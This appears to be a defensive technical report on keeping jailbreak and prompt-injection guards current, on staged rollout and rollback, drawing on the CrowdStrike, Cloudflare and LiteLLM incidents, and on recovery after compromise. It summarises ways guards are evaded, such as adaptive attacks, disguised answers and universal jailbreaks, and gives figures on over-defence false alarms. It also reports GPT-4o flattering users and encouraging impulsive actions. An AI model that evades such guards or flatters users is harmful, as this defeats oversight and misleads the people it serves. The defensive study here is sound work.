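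Wrongful refusals rose only slightly, though the increase may be larger on other queries, because the harmless test queries came from the same collection as the guard's harmless training examples. Writing the variants and training on them takes extra computing, but screening each message takes no more than before because retraining doesn't make the guard larger.

Peng and colleagues assume that someone will notice a successful attack afterwards and report it. They warn that this may not be enough if a single harmful answer could do great damage. Their altered attacks were also related to attacks the guard had seen, so the 93.6% is weak evidence of how well it would handle a wholly new strategy.

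### Retraining every week

Piet and colleagues tested a guard on gradual change and unfamiliar attacks. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, and trained the guard on the first month's data, using labels checked by people. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The researchers then retrained the guard every week on labels it had assigned itself. Over the whole test, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, and the guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. Labelling everything by hand each week gave the same result. The guard has three billion parameters, so retraining it takes far less computing power than retraining a leading model, although the training set grows every week.

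Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly, but they probably changed more slowly in the dataset than they do in real use. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled by popularity and combined with different harmful requests, so a template that a guard recognised one week would often appear again the next.

The method also needed enough checked data to start from. With only one week of it, the self-trained guard missed 2.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.3% of harmless queries. A guard retrained on human labels missed 0.2% at the same false-positive rate. Retraining the guard on only the half of the data it was least sure about gave slightly worse results than not retraining it. Uncertain cases can be the most useful for a human expert to label, but here the guard labelled them itself.

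Against two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were missing from the training data, the self-trained guard caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A second method, which Piet and colleagues call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. After the model gives a harmful answer, this method separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines it with ten other harmful requests. It reports a jailbreak if the new answers contain at least five different types of harm.

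Active monitoring recognises an attack by its effect, so the attack's wording matters less. But it can start only after the model gives a harmful answer, and it makes ten more requests for each suspected attack. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless queries, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the guard automatically. A firm could add the attacks that analysts confirm to the guard's next training set.

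### Guards trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the list to write training examples, and other tools then translate, reword or disguise them. To cover a new threat, the team edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the guards. Anthropic built these guards to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't measure protection against prompt injection.

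About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first version and found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable in practice. A later version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5% in tests with a collection of automated attacks. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. This version is practical to use, but the human testers did not attack it directly.

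*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) fixes a weakness in its predecessor, which used one guard to read the question and another to read only the answer. Attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a guard that reads both together, then looked for ways to run it with less computation.

The final system first checks traffic with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads numbers the language model already calculates while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger guard, and the system combines their scores. The table compares four versions. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

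| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One guard for question and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large guard | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less, but its gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average. If each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by luck. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large guard, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

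Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer baseline because it comes from their own tests of the previous generation, and the improvement over it is much smaller. A probe is also practical only for someone with access to the model's internals. The small firm could build one for its open model, but would have to train a new one whenever it changed models.

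### Retraining the agent itself

Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attack and repair for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that learns from its own successes and failures. According to ITPro, OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent mainly on the attacks that still succeed. TechInformed reports that OpenAI found a new class of injection through this testing and then released a retrained model with tighter safeguards.

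In a similar cycle at Google, Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with safe responses and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. They first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

They then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. Each attack was designed to make the agent leak a passport number through an email or calendar tool. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

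| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| B | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| C | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but an attacker will choose the method that works best. For the calendar tool, that was method A, whose success rate fell by only 5.4 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have offset some of the training's effect, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

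The new model's score on a public leaderboard matched those of other leading models, so the training had no obvious effect on its general usefulness. The leaderboard wouldn't necessarily show whether the model had started to ignore legitimate instructions in documents, so the small firm would need to test for this on its own tasks. The training requires extra computation during development but, unlike a guard, doesn't require a second model to run on every message.

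### Why old attacks are a poor test

Google's first test used attacks developed before the new defence existed. A real attacker can try an attack, see it fail and change it. Suppose each variant has an independent 1% chance of getting past a guard. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts.

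Limiting attempts helps only when attackers have to go through the firm's own system, because those who can download the same public guard can practise on their own computers. The firm should at least hide the guard's confidence score from outsiders, because attackers can use it to check whether a change to their prompt helped.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them, using automated attacks with plenty of computing power and a competition of more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. The results show that the original tests were too easy, but not how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

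Defenders have not generally claimed that their systems can withstand such attackers. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), but argued that finding and fixing weaknesses quickly can reduce the risk. Shi and colleagues had already concluded that training is not enough on its own and that every layer of a system needs its own protection. Nasr and colleagues accept that guards are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

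Piet and colleagues defend testing on a narrower set of attacks. They assume attackers don't adapt to the guard, and they leave out computer-optimised jailbreaks when training and testing for gradual change, because these are rarer, cost more and require expertise. This is reasonable for estimating how a guard handles common attacks. But cost is a weak barrier, since Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful injection against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A firm whose agent can reach valuable data should expect some attackers to adapt.

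### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A guard trained on many attacks may learn to react to particular words, whatever the sentence means. If "ignore" and "previous" often appear in injections, the guard may block a software manual that tells readers to ignore a previous error message. Researchers call this over-defence. It can get worse with each update if the training data contains new attacks but no harmless text that uses the same words.

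*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set for measuring false alarms. The researchers looked for words that were much more common in injections than in ordinary text, removed unsuitable ones and kept 113. Language models then wrote harmless sentences containing these words, so any alarm on the test is false. The sentences have three levels of difficulty, based on how many of the words each contains.

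*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often newer guards wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain trigger words. As the number of trigger words rose from one to three, the false alarm rate rose from 1.77% to 10.62% for Granite, from 0% to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard, and from 0% to 2.65% for Llama Guard 4. LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces, had no false alarms with any number of trigger words. There are only about 113 prompts for each number of trigger words, so one more false alarm adds almost a percentage point. A guard that never flagged anything would also score 0%, so LLaDA-Guard's result is useful only alongside a test on real attacks.

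Small error rates matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may read many documents during one task. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of documents and an agent reads 100 documents per task, about 63% of tasks will have at least one false block. At an error rate of 0.1%, the figure is just under 10%.

One remedy is to describe permitted content as carefully as forbidden content. To reduce wrongful refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded their list of permitted content, among other changes. The small firm could do the same by adding harmless manuals, bug reports and security articles to its guard's training data, including some that quote real injections.

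### Choosing what to change

The firm should first consider how much damage one successful attack could do. If the agent could leak customer records or publish altered code, no filter or guard is reliable enough to be the only protection. The firm should remove the permission that allows the damage, require a person's approval, or separate instructions from data as CaMeL does. It can use a filter rule while it makes that change.

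If the damage would be small and easy to undo, it is sensible to start with a quick patch that blocks a distinctive phrase from the reported attack. The firm can then have a language model write 50 variants of the attack and see how many get through. If more than a few do, the firm should generate a larger set and retrain the guard on it, along with older attacks so that it still catches them. Someone who knows how the new guard works should then spend a fixed time, perhaps a day, trying to get past it. If they keep succeeding, another round of retraining is unlikely to be enough, and the firm should change the design.

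Each change needs a test on four groups of text that the guard did not train on. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Test group | What it contains | Blocked by current guard | Blocked by updated guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Attacks from earlier incidents and public collections | 96% | 95% |
| New attacks | Variants of the newly reported attack | 20% | 94% |
| Unseen attacks | Strategies missing from the training data, including fresh attempts by a person | 15% | 18% |
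| Harmless look-alikes | Manuals, bug reports and other safe text with trigger words | 1% | 7% |

The update stops most variants of the new attack and keeps nearly all the old protection. But it blocks seven times as much harmless text, so the firm should add more harmless examples and retrain before using it. The update performs about the same as before on unseen attacks, so the agent's permissions still have to limit the damage from the next new strategy.

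The look-alike group should be large, because a guard that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless texts could still plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 1%. The firm should replace the unseen group after using it to adjust the guard, as with the detector's final test set. It should also run the tests on the whole agent. In Sharma and colleagues' human trials, an error in the surrounding software let some text through after the guard had correctly flagged it, and a test of the guard alone would have missed this.

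## Releasing an update in stages and withdrawing a bad one

An updated detector or guard can pass every accuracy test and still crash the machines it runs on or block software the firm needs. A staged release limits the damage by sending the update to a small group of machines first, then to more machines only if nothing fails. If something fails, the firm needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version, even on machines the update has broken.

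### What should stop a release

| Step | What the team does | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the file | Loads it in the same program that will use it, and checks its size, format and number of inputs | The file doesn't load, or any size or count differs from what the program can handle |
| Run regression tests | Checks that the new version still does what the current one does | It misses more known malware than a set limit allows, or blocks software the firm relies on |
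| Run it beside the old version | Lets both versions judge live files, but acts only on the old version's verdicts | Disagreements that nobody can explain, or a new version that is much slower |
| Release to a small group | Lets the new version act on a few varied machines | A crash, a rise in blocked work, or a machine that stops reporting |
| Widen | Sends it to larger groups in turn, with a wait between them | Any of the same signs in any group |
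| Keep the known-good version ready | Stores the previous version, the program that reads it and instructions for restoring it | A practice restoration fails |

The team should set its limits before it sees any results, because people can easily explain away a bad number on release day. It should practise the restoration before the small group gets the update, since the firm might need it from then on. It should also count a machine that stops reporting as a failure, because a crashed machine can't send an error report.

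Running both versions side by side lets analysts review the packages on which they disagree. Suppose the firm's detector checks 20,000 packages a week and the two versions disagree on 60. An analyst who reviews 80 packages a day can look at all 60 in a day, and will learn more than from comparing the total number of alarms. But this step can't show what happens once the new version starts blocking packages. For example, an agent that can't install one package may pick a worse one.

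### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon product puts a program called a sensor on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new sensor code, which includes the machine-learning models, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released "rapid response content", patterns that describe suspicious behaviour, without those stages so that it could keep pace with attackers.

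In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for almost five months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

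On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. When the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because all 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that checked each file before release compared it with the definition, which listed 21 fields, instead of the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike gives the success of four earlier releases of such patterns as one reason for its confidence. But none of them had used the 21st field, so their success didn't show that a pattern using it would work.

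The new patterns were only meant to gather data on possible attack techniques. An update that only collects data can therefore still do great damage if it runs inside a program the whole machine depends on. Where possible, the trial version should run in a separate process, so that a crash leaves the old version working.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to GeekWire. A sensor with the new file crashed its machine the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity. Releasing the file to a few hundred varied machines first, then waiting even a short time, would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

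Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but a crashed machine already had it on disk. Part of the sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of Windows. Windows loads this driver early in startup so that it can catch malware that also starts early. The machine could therefore crash again before it could download the correction.

Someone usually had to repair these machines by hand. Microsoft's *KB5042421* tells users to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential components, and delete the file. They might first need a recovery key to unlock the encrypted disk. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the first automated repairs to 22 July, three days after the crash. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* describes one method, in which the sensor quarantines the bad file if the machine can connect to CrowdStrike's cloud.

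By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of the number before the update. Both numbers include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use was probably lower.

Since 27 July 2024, CrowdStrike has checked the number of fields when it builds the sensor. It also wrote a fix that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and planned to release it to customers on 9 August. Its tests now put a specific value in every field. It tests each new pattern before releasing it to successively larger groups, with a wait after each group, and customers can choose when and where to receive new patterns.

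By mid-2025 CrowdStrike had added ways to recover from a bad update. Its *One Year Later* describes a sensor that detects repeated crashes and automatically switches the machine to safe mode. VentureBeat adds that customers can now pin content to one version. These accounts come largely from the company itself. heise's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that customers who delay security updates also take a risk, as they do with cooldowns for other software.

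### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file that lists the features it uses. At the time of the outage, Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it rapidly to its entire network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

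On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file, according to Cloudflare (2025). A query that had returned each feature once began returning duplicates, because it did not specify a database. The program that read the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the program stopped with an error, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't fully explain how about 60 features became more than 200.

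A staged change gives little protection if its output goes everywhere at once. Cloudflare's engineers updated the database gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The query ran every five minutes on some part of the database and produced a bad file only if engineers had already updated that part, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence, and the team at first suspected an attack.

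The team took more than two hours to focus on the file. At 14:24 UTC it stopped the system from creating and distributing new versions of the file, since a new bad file could otherwise have replaced a good one within minutes. The team then tested an earlier version, put it into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the program that handles traffic. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began, and the last services recovered at 17:06. The rollback was quick once the team knew what to roll back, so a list of recent changes, including those to databases and permissions, is useful during an incident.

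On an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the same bad file caused every request to receive a bot score of zero, without producing error pages. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. A release monitor that counted only crashes would have missed this failure, even though it could have caught the more obvious one in the other program.

### The emergency switch that caused an outage

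Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, while it was protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could examine. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. Cloudflare (2025) explains that this second change went through a different system, which reached every server within seconds.

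Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They had used it before, but never on a rule that runs other rules, and this time it set off an error that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to roll out such changes gradually, but it had not finished the work.

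A kill switch has to work fast, so it cannot go through days of staged release. Instead, the firm can test it beforehand on every kind of rule it may have to disable, then try it on one machine for a minute before using it everywhere.

Part of the repair work then caused a third outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task that was meant to remove internet address ranges only when customers had requested it. Because of a badly formed query, the task began removing all ranges, whether or not customers had asked. It removed them gradually, and when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 ranges, or 25% of those at risk.

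Stopping the task did not restore what it had deleted. Many customers could restore their own service, but for about 300 ranges the task had also removed settings that engineers had to restore. The incident lasted just over six hours. A rollback plan therefore has to cover the data an update changes as well as its code. If the small firm's new detector deletes the files it flags, reinstalling the old detector won't recover them, so the new version should only quarantine files during a trial.

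Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had completed the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. A program that receives a file it can't read keeps using the previous one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no previous file, the program either lets traffic through with reduced protection (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed), whichever would do less harm.

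The small firm's detector should also fail stale, falling back on its last usable model. If it has none, it should refuse new packages, because a coding agent can usually wait. An online shop that screens its visitors might reasonably fail open, letting them in unscreened.

Cloudflare's engineers had also depended on the company's own security products to reach their repair tools, so a large outage could lock them out. The company built backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. Some of its updates now go to free customers first. This protects paying customers, but it would miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use. A trial therefore also needs machines that use each important feature.

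### A faulty update that crashed nothing

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

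OpenAI took most of the steps a careful team would before releasing the update. Results from its standard tests were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have supported their concern. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

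The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judged it by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had partly trained the update on. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. Similarly, a drop in complaints can make a failing malware detector look better, so the firm needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on users' satisfaction, such as the detection rate on recently confirmed malware.

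OpenAI monitored the update for two days before concluding on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. A firm can likewise apply a quick partial fix first and then roll back carefully.

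OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. If any tester's unease could block a release indefinitely, useful security fixes would be delayed too. A fixed pause, perhaps a day, would give the tester time to turn the concern into a test that the new version either passes or fails.

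### How large the trial group should be

Suppose, for illustration, that a fault crashes 1 machine in 1,000. The chance that any one machine escapes is 0.999, so the chance that a trial group of n machines has at least one crash is

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a group of 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. More than a third of such groups would have no crashes, even though the average is one. A group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of revealing the fault. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about three times as many machines as the number in which the fault appears once on average.

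| Trial group | Chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|
| 20 machines | 2% |
| 100 machines | 10% |
| 1,000 machines | 63% |
| 3,000 machines | 95% |

A firm with 20 machines can't find rare faults this way and has to rely partly on its suppliers' trials. But it can test its own detector by counting packages instead of machines. If the new version wrongly blocks 1 harmless package in 1,000, running it beside the old one on 3,000 different packages gives the same 95% chance of at least one false alarm. At 20,000 packages a week, that takes about a day. Repeated copies of a package count only once, because the detector will give each copy the same result.

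The formula holds only if the fault affects machines at random. Many faults affect every machine of one kind and no others, as CrowdStrike's did with Windows machines running certain sensor versions. A trial on 3,000 machines would miss such a fault if it included none of the affected kind, though three of that kind would be enough to reveal it. The variety of machines in a trial therefore matters more than their number when a fault depends on the operating system, the version or the settings.

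The formula also assumes that someone will recognise the crash as a sign of the fault. Suppose 6 of the 3,000 machines normally crash each day for other reasons, and the update adds 3 more. Nine or more would crash on about 15% of days even without the update, so the total would be weak evidence of a fault. The team can compare the trial group with similar machines on the old version, or look at which program caused each crash.

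Waiting longer between groups gives slow faults time to appear. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines almost at once, but OpenAI took two days to recognise its problem. The firm could reasonably give an urgent blocking rule 15 minutes on a few machines and a retrained detector several days. Files that change every five minutes, like Cloudflare's, can't be given a long trial, so their safety depends mainly on automatic validation and the ability to keep the previous file.

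### When an attacker chooses the version

An attacker can use old versions too. If version 7 of a program has a flaw that version 8 fixes, someone who controls a download server can offer version 7 again. It will pass a simple signature check because the publisher's signature on it is still valid. The Update Framework's *Security*, from an open project for protecting software updates, calls this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering files the user's machine has already seen, so the machine doesn't detect that a newer version exists. Either attack could leave the small firm with a detector that misses new malware.

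The Update Framework (TUF) counters both attacks with small, signed metadata files that describe the current release. One file lists the approved downloads with their hashes and sizes. A second records the current version numbers of the metadata files, and a third, the timestamp file, identifies the latest version of the second. Each file has a version number and an expiry date.

The client, the updating program on the user's machine, first fetches the timestamp file. It checks the signature and rejects the file if its version number is lower than the last one accepted or its expiry date has passed. It then follows the chain to the list of downloads and checks the chosen file's hash.

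This still allows legitimate rollbacks, because the rising version number belongs to the metadata and not to the product. For example, suppose a client has accepted metadata version 57, which lists detector version 8, and the publisher then finds that detector 8 is faulty.

| What the client receives | Detector listed | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker resends metadata 56 | 7 | Rejects it, because 56 is lower than 57 |
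| An attacker keeps resending metadata 57 | 8 | Keeps detector 8 until the metadata expires, then reports a problem |
| The publisher signs metadata 58 | 7 | Accepts it and returns to detector 7 |

An attacker and the publisher can both offer the same old detector, but only the publisher can sign a new statement that it is the right one to use. The IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft standard for updating devices' built-in software, similarly uses a rising number to stop anyone from reverting an update "against the policies of the relevant authority", which leaves the authority free to revert it. If an update tool accepts only higher product version numbers, the publisher can re-release the contents of version 7 as version 9.

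The timestamp file's expiry date limits how long an attacker can hide new releases in a freeze attack without being noticed. Shortening the period from a week to a day reduces that time, but the publisher then has to sign a new file every day, and if the signing system failed for more than a day, every client would report a problem. A detector that needs frequent updates justifies the shorter period.

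A machine that has been off for a month will have an expired timestamp file. It should still compare the version numbers in a new timestamp file with those in the expired one. Otherwise an attacker could wait for machines to go offline and serve them old versions when they return. VMware describes a test of this case for TUF's reference software.

An attacker who steals a signing key can also give the metadata an enormous version number, which makes all later genuine updates look like rollbacks. This is called a fast-forward attack in TUF, which therefore recommends requiring several signatures, replacing stolen keys quickly and limiting the power of keys that stay online. These measures don't protect against a faulty release that the publisher approved, like CrowdStrike's, so staged release is still needed.

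The firm should also test that its update client applies these rules. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in a Go implementation of TUF that did not check correctly for rollback attacks, so an attacker could make clients install older software. The firm can use a test server to offer its client old metadata and then expired metadata, and confirm that the client refuses both.

An authorised rollback brings back every flaw that the withdrawn version had fixed. Before signing it, the publisher should check which flaws those are and whether attackers are using them. If they are, the publisher can block the affected feature until a corrected version is ready, or roll back to an intermediate version that has the security fix but not the fault.

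## Restoring a system after a compromise

Rolling back to an earlier version often fixes a faulty update, but it does not fix a compromise. If malware on the small firm's build machine copied a cloud password, the attacker still has the password after the firm reinstalls last week's software. A rollback also cannot recall the emails an infected agent sent or the packages it published. The firm has to deal with each of these separately, and doing so in the wrong order can destroy evidence or set off more damage.

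### The order of work

| Step | What the firm does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Disconnects the affected machines, agents and build pipelines | The malware keeps stealing and spreading |
| Preserve evidence | Copies disks, logs and suspicious files to storage the affected machines can't change | Nobody can work out what the attacker took |
| Date the entry | Looks for the earliest sign of the attacker | The firm restores a copy that already contains the malware |
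| Replace credentials | Revokes every key, token and password within the malware's reach, then issues new ones from a clean machine | The attacker comes back as a legitimate user |
| Rebuild | Installs known-good versions on a new or erased machine | A hidden program survives the clean-up |
| Verify | Compares files, accounts and settings with records from before the entry | The firm overlooks a changed setting or an extra account |
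| Reconnect | Restores access one part at a time and watches each part | A missed infection spreads through the whole system again |

Evidence can disappear quickly. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes an August 2026 wave of malware that monitors a stolen token and deletes its own monitoring program after about 24 hours. One of that program's files records when it started, which helps date the infection. SANS advises disconnecting the machine without shutting it down, then copying the program's files and recording their hashes before deleting anything. Nobody should run the copied files to see what they do.

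Visible damage may appear long after attackers first get in. The attackers who published malicious versions of the security scanner Trivy on 19 March 2026 had first stolen an access token in late February. A firm that dated the start of such an attack to the first malicious release would be about three weeks too late.

### How a scanner led to two malicious releases of LiteLLM

The compromise of Trivy led to the compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how they think it happened. LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy to scan the code before each release, but it fetched Trivy without pinning the version and so picked up a malicious one. All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, where the passwords for publishing LiteLLM were permanently stored. Trivy could therefore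 read those passwords, although it didn't need them.

The scan itself would have given little warning. Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the malicious versions still ran the normal scan, so users got the output they expected.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the Python registry, and thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. Both versions stole passwords, keys and tokens. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the affected part of LiteLLM, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

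FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company found the malware. An MCP plugin in the coding assistant Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led an engineer to investigate. Without that bug, the malware might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without pinning the version was at risk, including people who got it indirectly through another package. Users of the company's official Docker image were safe because the image pins its dependencies. People who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or who installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub, were also safe. Daniel Hnyk analyzed 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed the malicious versions (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*).

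### Forty minutes or three hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes.

The company's figure of 40 minutes from upload to quarantine is almost certainly wrong, because PyPI didn't receive its first report of the malware until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

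The download count is also evidence against the 40-minute figure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. That would be about 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, but PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate, for all versions together, at roughly 1,700. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, it comes to about 780 a minute. PyPI compared this rate with the normal one and estimated that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version.

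Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads but assumed that the versions were available for only 46 minutes, so the count probably covers only part of the attack. The 27-minute gap between PyPI's total and NHS England's remains unexplained.

A firm checking its own machines should use the widest plausible time window. Despite its 40-minute figure, LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. Checking a few extra hours of logs takes little work, whereas missing an installation could leave stolen credentials in use.

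### The estimate of 434,000 affected pipelines

In August 2026, a much larger figure of 434,000 exposed build pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations began to circulate. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, traces it to a report by CloudSEK, another security firm. The figure comes from a reconstruction of which pipelines the wider campaign could have exposed. It is not a count of pipelines that installed LiteLLM or of credentials the attackers used.

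The 434,000 pipelines are more than three times the 119,000 downloads, which supports this reading, although one download can serve several pipelines if a company keeps a local copy. A third firm, SOCRadar, thinks that many of the named organisations were exposed earlier, through Trivy. StepSecurity analysed the same disclosure and counted 78,330 stolen secrets from 2,186 organisations between 19 and 24 March.

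An organisation on such a list has reason to check its logs again, especially if it removed the package in March without replacing its credentials. But being on the list doesn't prove that it ever installed the malicious LiteLLM.

### Showing that earlier releases were clean

Users needed a version they could safely return to, so the company audited its earlier releases. For each one, it downloaded the published file, calculated its hash, searched it for known signs of the malware and compared its contents with the matching source code on GitHub. An outside group, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 releases.

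All the audited releases passed. The published list covers 20 PyPI releases, going back to 1.81.3, and 20 Docker images, going back to 1.78.0. A firm that wanted to return to an older PyPI release would have to make the comparison itself.

Comparing a release with its source code works well when attackers upload a file directly to the registry, as they did with LiteLLM, but fails when they have also changed the source. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack in which malicious files were added to the project's main source code under a maintainer's name. The project's own release process published them a day later, so the release and the source would have matched. Because of this limitation, LiteLLM also had to check its source, and it brought in Google's Mandiant team to help. It reports that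 nobody had added malicious code to the main branch.

Old version labels can also mislead. In the Trivy compromise, attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels on a widely used Trivy component to malicious code, and they copied the original authors' names and dates to make the changes look old. Aqua Security found the forgery partly because changes dated 2021 or 2022 were recorded as building on one from March 2026. A firm that used a label to restore an old version would have installed the malware, so firms need to choose the version by its hash.

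FutureSearch advises clearing the package manager's cache, because a rebuild may otherwise reinstall the malicious file from it.

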